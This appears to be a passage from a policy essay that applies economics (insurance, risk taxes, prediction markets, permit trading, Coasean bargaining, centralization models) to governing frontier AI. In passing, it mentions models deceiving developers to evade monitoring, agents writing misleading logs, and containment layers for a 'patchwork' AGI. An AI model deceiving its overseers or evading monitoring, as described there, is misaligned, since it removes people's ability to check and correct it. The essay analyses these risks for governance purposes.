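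The developers know about this gap. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers are able to cover. Its insurance had not fully covered a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. In the release example, a fair premium for $500 billion of cover would be $50 million, which is less than the $100 million the developer gains by releasing early. The premium would cancel that gain only if cover reached about $1 trillion. Nobody would sell such a policy, so a law that required it would amount to a ban. If the law required $5 billion of cover instead, the insurer would care only about the first $5 billion of harm.

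Governments faced this problem with nuclear power. US law makes reactor operators buy private insurance and share the cost of any large accident, up to a total of about $16 billion. The public bears the risk of losses above that. Because each operator may have to pay for the others' accidents, each has a reason to care how the others run their plants. A similar arrangement could give frontier developers the same incentive.

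Some people worry more that insurers' caution will hold back useful AI. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four government measures to build a proper AI insurance market. Such a market would probably help a great deal with ordinary accidents. It would also produce a record of claims, which insurers need to tell careful customers from careless ones.

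### Charging for risk in advance

A company pays a tax on risk before anything goes wrong. In the release example, the tax would be $1 billion, the expected harm to society from skipping the tests. A company with $50 billion can pay that, though it could not pay for the accident, so bankruptcy no longer protects it. It can avoid the tax by finishing its tests or by reducing the risk as much in another way.

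But the tax authority has to know how large the risk is. If it thinks the chance of an accident is 1 in 200,000, it will set the tax at $50 million, and the developer will pay it and release the model early. By contrast, a court that only awards compensation needs no forecast, but it can't collect for the worst harms. Punitive damages require a forecast and can still be too small, though the court makes that forecast after people have learned something from a real accident.

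Andrei and Garlappi (2025), in *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, propose a scheme meant to work without precise knowledge of the harm. Each company pays or receives money based on how far its behaviour is from the market average, at a rate that depends on the outcome for everyone. Suppose three factories emit 8, 10 and 12 tons of a pollutant, and the rate is $5 a ton if the measured damage is mild and $50 if it is severe. The factory that emitted 12 tons pays $10 or $100, and the one that emitted 8 tons receives the same amount. A manager who expects severe damage will cut emissions now, without having to tell anyone what she knows.

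This is an ingenious way to use dispersed knowledge when damage appears gradually and everyone can see it. It would work badly for an AI catastrophe, because the rate would stay low until the catastrophe happened, and afterwards there might be nobody left to pay or to receive the money.

### Betting on accidents

A prediction market comes closest to a price for risk in Hayek's sense. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if an event happens. If it trades at 10 cents, the traders collectively think the chance is roughly 10 per cent. The authority only has to write the question and decide later whether the event occurred. An engineer who knows the price is too low can profit by buying, and her purchase raises the price without her having to explain her reasons.

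Such bets work poorly for catastrophes. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, so we could learn nothing about the probability from its price. Even for survivable disasters, a contract that pays $1 if a 1 in 10,000 event happens is worth a hundredth of a cent. Trading fees would easily hide the difference between that price and the price for a 1 in 100,000 event.

Smaller events are more promising. The July text of the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), since revised, defines a "critical safety incident" to include theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), loss of control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring. People could trade on how many such incidents developers will report next year. But the engineer who knew most would probably break her employment contract by trading,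 and a developer that disliked the market price could lower it by reporting fewer incidents.

A prediction market's prices can also reflect a correlation without showing cause and effect. Suppose one contract covers accidents at companies that delay their releases and another covers accidents at companies that don't. If companies delay mainly when a model worries them, the prices may imply more accidents after delays, even if the delays made every one of those models safer. A developer can also ignore a prediction market without penalty, so the price would matter only if an insurer, a regulator or the developer's own board acted on it.

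### Private regulators with public goals

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed making regulation competitive. Under their "regulatory markets", a government would set the results it wants and license private regulators that could achieve them, and every developer would have to hire one. The private regulators would write the detailed rules, choose the tests and compete for customers by finding less burdensome ways to achieve those results. The government would need to judge whether the results were good enough, but it would not need to know how to produce them.

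The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would move partly in this direction by relying on independent verification organisations. Frontier developers already admit outside evaluators, but on terms the companies have agreed to and without a public goal the evaluators must meet.

A private regulator paid by the developers it oversees may compete by being lenient. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported that dirty factories met the legal limit. In an experiment that Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan published in 2013, some factories instead had randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that others would recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report a false pass, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.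 An AI regulator could copy this arrangement without knowing much about AI.

The rechecking would be harder to copy, because it required an instrument that measured pollution correctly. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly argued that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, including evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits, rely on methods that don't exist yet. If catastrophes are rare, good and bad private regulators will both have clean records. The government would then have to judge them by their methods, and would need much of the knowledge that the scheme was supposed to let it do without.

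### Prices or a fixed limit

Taxes and liability put a price on risk and let companies decide how much risk to take at that price. A fixed limit sets the amount of risk directly, whatever it costs companies to comply. The economist Martin Weitzman compared the two approaches in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). In his model, companies know their own costs, but the regulator is uncertain about them.

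Suppose that safety comes in units. The authority plans for the amount at which it expects the marginal benefit (the value of one more unit) to equal the marginal cost. Costs then turn out higher or lower than expected. Under a limit, companies provide the planned amount whatever it costs. If they face a charge for each unit they leave out, they provide less safety when it turns out to be expensive and more when it is cheap. The charge therefore saves money but makes the amount of safety uncertain. Weitzman showed that the advantage of using a price is

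σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

where σ² is the variance of the shock to marginal cost. B″ is the slope of marginal benefit, which is negative because each extra unit is worth less than the one before. C″ is the slope of marginal cost, which is positive because each extra unit is harder to provide. A positive result favours a price, and a negative one favours a limit.

The formula is easiest to follow for a single shock. If marginal cost is θ higher than expected, companies facing a price cut back by θ/C″ units, which brings their marginal cost back down to the price. Compared with sticking to the plan, this saves θ²/(2C″) in unexpected costs. But the missing units become more valuable as safety gets scarcer, so society loses an extra −B″θ²/(2C″²). The difference is θ²(B″ + C″)/(2C″²), and averaging over all possible shocks replaces θ² with σ².

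With σ² = 1 and C″ = 1, the slope of marginal benefit decides the matter:

| B″ | Saving on costs | Loss from uneven safety | Advantage of a price |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.5 | 2 | −1.5 |
| −0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | +0.375 |

A known threshold for catastrophe resembles the case in which B″ is −4. If a little less safety would let a dangerous model escape its developer's control, the units of safety that prevent the escape are worth an enormous amount, and any beyond them are worth little. If the price were slightly too low, developers could cross the threshold, so it is better to fix the limit and accept that the cost of meeting it may be high. For ordinary errors, such as wrong answers to customers, each extra mistake does about as much harm as the last, so a price works better.

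The argument for a fixed limit is weaker if nobody knows where the threshold is. Suppose it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 units of safety. Each additional unit then reduces the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, so the marginal benefit is constant, B″ is zero, and the formula gives +0.5 in favour of a price. A fixed limit is therefore attractive only if the authority knows roughly where the threshold is.

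Weitzman's model also assumes that the authority knows the slopes of the marginal cost and benefit curves, can measure the amount of safety, can enforce whatever it chooses and does not revise it once costs become clear. An AI regulator would lack these advantages. The model treats both curves as straight lines, at least near the planned amount, but benefits change abruptly at a real threshold. Uncertainty about benefits can be ignored when choosing between a price and a limit only if it is unrelated to uncertainty about costs. For AI the two may well be related, because an unexpected jump in a model's abilities could make safety both harder to achieve and more valuable. A price would then produce less safety just when people needed more, which is another argument for a limit.

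### A limit that companies can trade

Officials can limit total pollution without telling each company how much to cut. Suppose two power plants must together cut their pollution by 20,000 tons, and a ton costs $200 to remove at one plant and $600 at the other. If officials order each plant to cut 10,000 tons, the total cost is $8 million. If they instead issue permits for the remaining pollution and let the plants trade, the plant with lower costs will make the whole cut for $4 million and sell its spare permits to the other. Pollution falls by the same amount, and officials don't need to know either plant's costs.

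The United States did this on a large scale in 1990, when Congress capped power plants' emissions of sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. Each permit allowed one ton, monitors in the chimneys measured emissions, and a plant without enough permits owed $2,000 for every extra ton. According to the Environmental Protection Agency, the plants in the programme emitted 17.3 million tons in 1980 and 5.1 million in 2010, well below the cap of 8.95 million. Later, stricter rules caused some of this drop.

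An earlier law had in effect forced new coal plants to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the smoke, even where burning cleaner coal would have cut emissions enough. Under the permit system, many plants switched to low-sulphur coal from Wyoming, which the railways had begun to carry more cheaply. The programme's designers didn't have to foresee this. But the permits treated a ton of pollution that drifted over a city the same as a ton that drifted over empty land. Hayek thought that totals compiled for a central authority would lose this kind of detail. The price of a permit also rose above $1,000 in 2005 and fell almost to zero by 2012, as courts and regulators changed the surrounding rules. A company that had spent heavily on scrubbers so that it could sell permits would have earned much less than it expected.

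The ideal unit for an AI programme to count would be the probability of catastrophe, but no monitor exists that could measure it. If one did, a government might accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe each year and divide it into 100 permits, each allowing a chance of one in a million. Small probabilities add up almost exactly, so developers could trade these permits as the power plants traded tons.

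Computing power is much easier to count. Hashim and colleagues report that under the SAFE AI Act draft, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could require companies to limit the inputs to frontier development or how fast capabilities grow. A common cap on inputs would leave engineers free to decide how to use them. It would also protect a cautious company from losing ground to its rivals. Anthropic, for example, has delayed training its next model while asking for mandatory checks on AI, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*.

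But danger does not rise in proportion to computing power. Two plants that each emit half a ton do roughly as much harm as one that emits a ton, while two models each trained with half the computing power may both be harmless when a single model trained with all of it is not. Trading could therefore make things worse by letting one developer buy enough permits to train the most dangerous system. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing power, so the cap would have to fall over time, and somebody would have to judge how fast. The cap could also restrict experiments that make AI safer, since they use computing power too.

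A cap on computing power would probably work best as a crude outer limit, with a separate limit on each training run and no trading between the two. Companies could choose their own methods within these limits. Officials would still need to know roughly how much computing power is too much, but they wouldn't have to rank research projects or prescribe safeguards.

### Bargaining over risk

People sometimes deal with an externality by negotiating. The CORE Econ textbook's *Market successes and failures* describes banana plantations that harm fishermen. If the fishermen pay the owners to grow fewer bananas, both groups can be better off. Ronald Coase argued that such bargains might be preferable to government intervention. The bargains don't require an official to know what the fish or bananas are worth, but they often fail because it takes too much time and money to bring everyone together.

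Séb Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), suggests that AI agents could remove much of this cost. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity for the Cosmos Institute. If everyone had an agent to negotiate for them, a company that wanted to fly delivery drones at night could offer each household on the route a price for the noise. A light sleeper would ask for more than a deaf neighbour, and the council would not have to find out how much the noise bothered each of them. The state would guarantee the framework for bargaining instead of choosing the outcome. At a minimum, it would have to know who holds which rights and whether people keep their agreements.

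Bargaining through AI agents is an appealing way to settle local disputes that today's rules handle badly, but it is mostly untested. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* announced a large live experiment with AI agents at Edge Esmeralda, and noted that most earlier experiments had taken place in artificial settings. A reader of Krier's essay objected on the Cosmos Institute site that people with more powerful agents, who would mostly be rich, might win the bargains. The state could perhaps guarantee everyone a decent agent, but it would then have to decide what counts as decent.

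Easy negotiation may not be enough to produce a stable agreement when several parties are involved. Suppose that three companies could gain $100 million by all agreeing, while any two could gain $80 million by making a deal without the third. If they split the $100 million equally, each gets about $33 million, and any two would do better to leave and take $40 million each. The excluded company can then offer one of them $45 million to switch, which leaves out another company that can make its own offer. No division is stable, because giving every pair at least $80 million would take $120 million in total. *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (2025) discusses this problem and reports that Coase himself didn't think it undermined the practical value of his idea. Faster agents might only replace one deal with another more quickly, unless the framework made agreements binding.

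Bargaining over catastrophic risk is much harder than bargaining over drones, because almost everyone alive would be a party and a single person who refused any price could block the deal. If refusals didn't count, the state would be deciding how much risk people had to accept. A developer also can't credibly promise compensation for a disaster that would destroy it, so it would have to pay people beforehand, and they would need to know the size of the risk to name a sensible price.

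Many of the possible victims haven't been born, so no agent can find out what they want. A government could appoint a trustee to negotiate for them, but she couldn't ask them what risk they would accept or what they would want in return. She would have to decide for them, as a regulator does.

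## Whether AI makes central direction easier

An AI agent that understood a household well enough to bargain on its behalf could also report the household's wishes to a central authority. If similar agents reported what every engineer, shopkeeper and nurse knew, a central body might know more than Hayek assumed it could. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig formally modelled this possibility and worked out when control should move to the centre.

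### Two cafés and a headquarters

The model has two local managers and a headquarters, as in a chain of two cafés. Before any money comes in, each manager decides how much effort to put into learning what her neighbourhood likes, and headquarters decides how much to put into the chain. No contract can specify this effort, so people work harder when they expect to keep more of what it earns. How much they keep depends on who owns the cafés.

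The three parties divide the income by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that pays each party the average of what it would add to the business across all the orders in which they could join. In three of the six possible orders, a given manager joins before headquarters and adds only what she can earn alone, because managers in the model can't work together without headquarters. In one order, she joins when only headquarters is present. In the other two, she joins after both headquarters and the other manager.

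Suppose that a little extra effort by a manager would bring in $1 if she worked with headquarters and they had only her café. Working alone, she would get α dollars from the same effort, where α is her local autonomy, a number between 0 and 1. If headquarters could run both cafés together, the effort would bring in λ dollars, where λ is the coordination gain and is at least 1. Leaving out the part that is the same under both arrangements, her reward for the extra effort is:

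- 1/6 + α/2 if she owns her café
- λ/6 if headquarters owns both cafés, since she can then earn nothing alone

Central ownership gives her more reason to work if λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α. If α is 0.2, coordination has to make her effort more than 1.6 times as valuable. Headquarters also invests more when it owns the cafés, so central ownership can sometimes be the better arrangement with a smaller gain from coordination.

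All this assumes that headquarters can use what the manager knows. Suppose instead that she can't pass on her knowledge of the neighbourhood and that her café is worthless without it. Then, while the other manager is absent, headquarters can run only one café, even if it owns both. Her reward under central ownership falls from λ/6 to 1/6, which is less than the 1/6 + α/2 she gets under local ownership whenever she could earn anything alone. Local ownership is therefore better, however large the coordination gain would have been.

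Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI will make much of this knowledge transferable. It can read old records, learn from recordings of skilled people at work, and find patterns that no human had noticed. A shopkeeper used to know better than any executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's headquarters can now work this out from sales data. Once the café's knowledge is transferable, its headquarters can own that knowledge along with the café, and central ownership is again better if λ exceeds 1 + 3α.

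The model captures only part of Hayek's argument. All three parties eventually cooperate and use everything they know, whoever owns the cafés, so nobody makes a bad decision out of ignorance. Ownership affects only how hard they work beforehand. That effect matters for AI safety too, since an evaluator may not look as hard if she expects a central agency to take over whatever she finds. But the model leaves out the possibility that an agency approves a dangerous AI system because a report omitted something. It also counts only the three parties' income, so a merger of AI developers could pass its test while making a catastrophe more likely for everyone else.

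### How much one office can handle

Headquarters may receive all the local knowledge and still lack the time to use it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore extend the model to *N* local units, of which headquarters can handle only *K*. Central ownership is then better if

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With two units and enough capacity for both, this is the same condition as before. With ten units and α = 0.2, the coordination gain has to exceed these values:

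| Units that headquarters can handle | Coordination gain needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1.2 |

The requirement is steep when capacity (*K*) is low because a unit that headquarters owns but has no time for gains nothing from coordination, and its manager can no longer run it alone. AI raises *K* by letting one office read and compare far more material than its staff could.

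But AI will probably raise *N* as well. Suppose an agency directs ten safety research groups and can keep up with all of them. AI then lets it keep up with 50, but also makes groups so easy to start that there are soon 100. The coordination gain the agency needs rises from 1.2 to 2.4, even though it can keep up with five times as many groups.

The two parameters also differ between kinds of safety work. Incident reports are much more useful when somebody compares them all, so λ is high, and a company can do little with its own few reports, so α is low. A researcher with an unusual idea about how models represent their aims may be able to work alone for months. If her α were 0.8, central control would need a coordination gain of 3.4 in the two-unit version, and it is hard to see what would produce a gain that large.

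### Cookies and supermarkets

Most of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence comes from American retail. In the 1980s a computer system at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies sent each shop instructions on when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its shops to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers decided what each shop would stock. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of US retail spending in 1982 but only about a quarter in 2017. The four largest firms' share rose from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent.

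These cases show that information technology can let headquarters take over decisions from people on the spot without ruining the business, but the conditions are unusually favourable. Headquarters can see by the evening how many cookies a shop sold, and a bad forecast wastes a few trays of dough. Walmart also buys its goods at market prices and loses customers to rivals if it plans badly, so it resembles the enterprise that Mises thought could calculate because it operated within a market. An agency directing safety research would have neither quick results nor rivals.

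The figures on market share are weaker evidence, because a chain of any size can leave its shop managers a lot of freedom or none. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that past trends may not predict what more powerful AI will do.

### What stays local, and what moves outwards

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also consider why some decisions might stay local. Machines learn common cases well but can fail on rare ones, for which there is little data, and in medicine the most dangerous errors occur in rare cases. A signal can take about 20 minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to make some of its own decisions. People may also insist on a human judge or pilot even if a machine would do better, and privacy laws may prevent anyone from pooling the data. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy, though they think local decisions may remain valuable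 in turbulent periods.

The problem of rare cases is serious for AI safety because the failures that matter most may be ones that nobody has seen. Neither a central system nor the people on the spot have data on these failures, but the people on the spot may be the first to notice something odd. Frontier AI is also changing fast enough to count as turbulent.

AI might also move knowledge in the opposite direction. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, points out that a café chain's headquarters has plenty of tacit knowledge of its own, for example about marketing and supply chains, while many of the local manager's tasks are already in a manual. With a good enough AI system, the manager could forecast demand and manage stock as well as headquarters does, and might no longer need headquarters. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without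 AI in an innovation challenge. The comparison slightly favors individuals, because teams can use AI too.

In AI safety, a three-person evaluation group might soon run tests that once required a department. It would still depend on a frontier developer for access to unreleased models, and probably for the AI system that ran the tests. Goldfarb likewise thinks decentralization depends on AI spreading widely, which depends on competition among developers and on how governments regulate them.

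### Can computing replace competition?

Many economists in Mises and Hayek's tradition think the model behind this discussion is wrong to assume that local knowledge already exists somewhere. Boettke and Candela (2023) argue in *On the feasibility of technosocialism* that advances in computing can't replace the process by which competitors discover things. Robert Gmeiner and Mario Harper have also argued that the knowledge a planner needs arises only when people trade, as have Steven Phelan and Nikolai Wenzel. An AI system with a record of every purchase ever made would still lack the price of something nobody had offered for sale.

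In *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate*, Dapprich and Greenwood argue that advances in technology do matter for socialist planning. They describe a stalemate in which one side points to faster computers and the other answers that this misunderstands what Mises and Hayek meant by calculation.

Each side is partly right about Lange's motor factories. An AI system could read every customer complaint and notice that people were waiting for waterproof motors, a category missing from the board's records. This would fix one of the worst faults in Lange's scheme. But the AI could only guess whether people would pay for a kind of motor that nobody had built. A private inventor would also have to guess, but she could build the motor even if the board thought she was wrong.

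The claim that knowledge arises only in exchange is a weaker objection to directing safety research centrally than to planning an economy. Researchers learn whether a monitor works by trying to fool it, which requires no sale. A director could order the experiment and read the result. The Austrian argument still supports leaving some researchers free to test ideas that the director considers hopeless, since otherwise nobody would find out when the director was wrong.

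The debate reached a wider audience in 2023, when Acemoglu asked, without recommending central planning, whether AI might improve it enough to change Hayek's conclusion. In Mercatus Center's *Pete Boettke on Austrian Economics and the Knowledge Problem*, the interviewer recalls that he and about 30 others responded by sending Acemoglu the paper on technosocialism. Acemoglu worried that AI could also weaken the decentralized use of knowledge if millions of people asked the same few systems what to buy, study or believe. They would still decide separately, but would use much less knowledge of their own. Safety researchers who all asked one model which problems were promising would be like funders who all follow the same adviser.

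### Managers and markets made of AI agents

Economists can't run one country twice, once with a planner and once without, but anyone can give the same tasks to AI agents organised in different ways. Rohit Krishnan did this in 2026 with 15 tasks in coding, reasoning and synthesis. He compared a single strong model with a managing model that split up each task among three workers, and with a market in which three models bid for the work. Strange Loop Canon's *Why Coase needs Hayek* gives the results:

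| Arrangement | Average score out of 10 | Score on reasoning tasks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 7.2 | 7.1 | $1.34 |
| Single model | 7.2 | 5.1 | $1.69 |
| Managing model | 6.7 | 5.2 | $5.33 |

The manager cost four times as much as the market and did worse. But the comparison covered only 15 tasks, and much of the market's lead in reasoning came from one probability problem that only the market solved. The market also let a second model try when the first failed. Krishnan thinks these retries helped more than the bidding, which was poor. On coding tasks, which reward one continuous line of thought, the single model usually did best.

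A more careful test with real software problems had the opposite result. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) asked six models to estimate their chances of solving each of 93 problems. Each model solved between 75 and 81 per cent, but their average estimates ranged from 61 to 93 per cent. The most overconfident model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, won 85 per cent of its simulated auctions. When the same six models worked on 50 of the problems, they solved 27 with a central model assigning the work and 23 with a market assigning it. They had solved 29 with the same market in an earlier run, so the central model's lead could easily be luck.

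Those models lacked the local knowledge that bids are supposed to convey. When the researchers told each model how well it had done on other problems, the market solved 28. In *Agent, Know Thyself! (and bid accordingly)*, Fradkin favours a hybrid in which agents bid and a central allocator gives less weight to bids from agents with a poor record of judging their own abilities. Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested and may judge their own abilities better.

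Researchers have also built markets in which agents learn to bid from experience. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), each agent buys an unfinished task from the previous one, works on it and sells it to the next. The agent that finishes the task collects the reward. An earlier agent profits only if its work makes the task more valuable to the next buyer, so the sale prices pass the reward back to the agents that contributed. The market solved 74.8 per cent of a set of hard mathematics problems, compared with 72.6 per cent for a central model that decided when to keep working on an answer.

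The market collapsed when each step had only one possible buyer. A sole buyer offered almost nothing, the sellers could not cover their costs, and one bankruptcy led to another until the chain failed. With four competitors at each step, every bidding method worked. A safety group that only one developer or funder would pay is in much the same position as those sellers. Gemp and colleagues also relied on a central model to assess the work in progress, and this assessment made up almost half the cost of their test on news research. In that test, the market solved 73 per cent of the tasks with one method of learning to bid and only 40 per cent with another, so somebody still had to design the market well.

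*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) draws directly on Hayek. Its agents earn and spend money, and new agents replace those that go bankrupt. In the best run on a mathematics test, a population of agents that could each do only part of a problem improved from 15.9 to 57 per cent, compared with 51.9 per cent for an agent that could do every part. The population's average across runs was 43.9 per cent, which is worse than the complete agent. The system did better against its rivals on some other tasks, such as designing computer chips.

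Single agents often beat groups when both have the same resources. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave both the same amount of text in which to think, and used questions that require several facts in sequence. Except when the allowance was too small for any real reasoning, the single agent did best or was statistically tied with the best group. They explain this with a theorem from information theory. If *C* is everything the single agent has in front of it, *M* is the set of messages that members of a group write from *C*, and *Y* is the right answer, then

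I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*)

where I measures how much one thing tells you about another. In other words, a summary can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises.

Hayek made a similar point about the statistics that reach a planner, but here it favours the centre because the single agent starts with all the facts. The experiment shows that dividing up knowledge is wasteful when one agent already has it all, which Hayek had no reason to deny. Tran and Kiela also predict that groups can catch up when a single agent has too much material to use well, which is closer to a planner's situation.

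Whether a group of AI agents does better than a single agent depends heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising agents. The best group, in which a central agent coordinated the work, did 81 per cent better than a single agent on financial analysis, a task that divides neatly into parts. The worst group did 70 per cent worse than a single agent on planning tasks in which each step depended on the last. Adding agents tended to hurt once a single agent could solve more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. Mistakes multiplied about 17-fold when agents worked without checking each other and about 4-fold when a central agent checked their work, which suggests that central checking may be worthwhile even where central planning is not.

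In all these experiments, someone outside the group knew the right answer or judged the result, and the markets paid out accordingly. Safety research has no such outside judge. A market of AI agents could probably find inexpensive ways to pass a safety test, but someone else would have to judge whether the test was any good.

### What AI researchers leave behind

Human researchers seldom write down the ideas they drop after ten minutes, whereas an AI agent that does research usually leaves a log of its commands and results, including the failures. Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. If this continues, much of the know-how of AI research will move from people's heads into the models and records of a few companies.

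This could help an overseer a great deal. If AI agents had found the flaw in the popular monitor from the earlier example, an inspector with access to their logs could have had another model search them for such flaws and learned of it the same day. METR's evaluators relied partly on staff interviews to find out how fast Anthropic's research was moving. A few evaluators with good AI tools could one day compare records from several companies and might notice that two had separately seen the same warning sign.

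But a company can copy know-how without anyone understanding it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig count a model's weights as codified knowledge, which is reasonable for a business that only wants to use that knowledge in more places. An overseer who received the same weights could run the model and still not know why it behaved as it did, or whether it would behave differently outside a test. AI may therefore make it much easier for a central body to direct research than to check whether the results are safe.

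The logs may also leave out the reason for a decision, and an agent with bad aims might write a misleading account. An overseer would probably need AI to read so much material, and if it used a model from the company it was inspecting, that model might have the same blind spots as the agents that wrote the logs. The overseer also needs a legal right to see the logs, because otherwise only the developers will be better informed.

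### Who would hold the power

A body that could gather everyone's knowledge would also depend less on their cooperation. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that economic centralization can turn into political power. Companies with concentrated profits can spend more on lobbying, and those whose AI systems summarise the news can influence what voters hear. If AI makes some skills less valuable, people may also invest less in their education, which could weaken democracy over time.

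*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares powerful AI to oil. A government funded by oil has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, because it doesn't depend on their taxes. Governments and companies that rely on AI for most of their work could become similarly indifferent to people. Drago and Laine therefore want to spread AI capabilities widely, so that people remain useful and hard to ignore, and to strengthen democratic institutions. They would also build defences against the worst dangers of AI, so that governments have less reason to centralise it.

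This is a strong argument against letting one company or government control all advanced AI, including through a single state project. It is a weaker argument for giving everyone every capability. Goldfarb warns that decentralization could make cyberattacks and advanced weapons available to more people, and the unilateralist's curse gets worse with each person who can act alone. A government could restrict the few most dangerous capabilities and leave the rest widely available, if it could identify the dangerous ones.

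Wide use of an AI system also does not guarantee dispersed control over it. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, but one company could change it for all of them. People would have more independence if they could choose between several developers, and more still if they could run a capable model on their own computers. But nobody could then recall the model if it turned out to be dangerous.

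Keeping capability dispersed might not prevent a very powerful system from emerging. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, considers a "patchwork" AGI made up of many specialised agents, none of which is generally capable by itself. It gives an economic reason to expect one, based partly on dispersed knowledge: a single top model is too expensive for most tasks, so people will use cheaper specialists that suit their particular needs and let the specialists hire each other. Testing each agent separately could miss what they can do together, so the paper suggests watching for groups that routinely solve problems that no member could solve alone.

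The paper proposes four layers of protection: a well-designed market for the agents, safety measures for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. The market would be separate from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data only through approved gateways, and humans would check certain outputs before they affected the real world.

The operator of such a market would not have to tell the agents what to do, so it would need far less knowledge than Lange's board. But it could see what passed through the gateways and decide which agents to let in. If one company or government ran the only market, it would have much of the power that Drago and Laine want to keep dispersed. Several operators would each have less power, but agents could cooperate across markets in ways no single operator would see.
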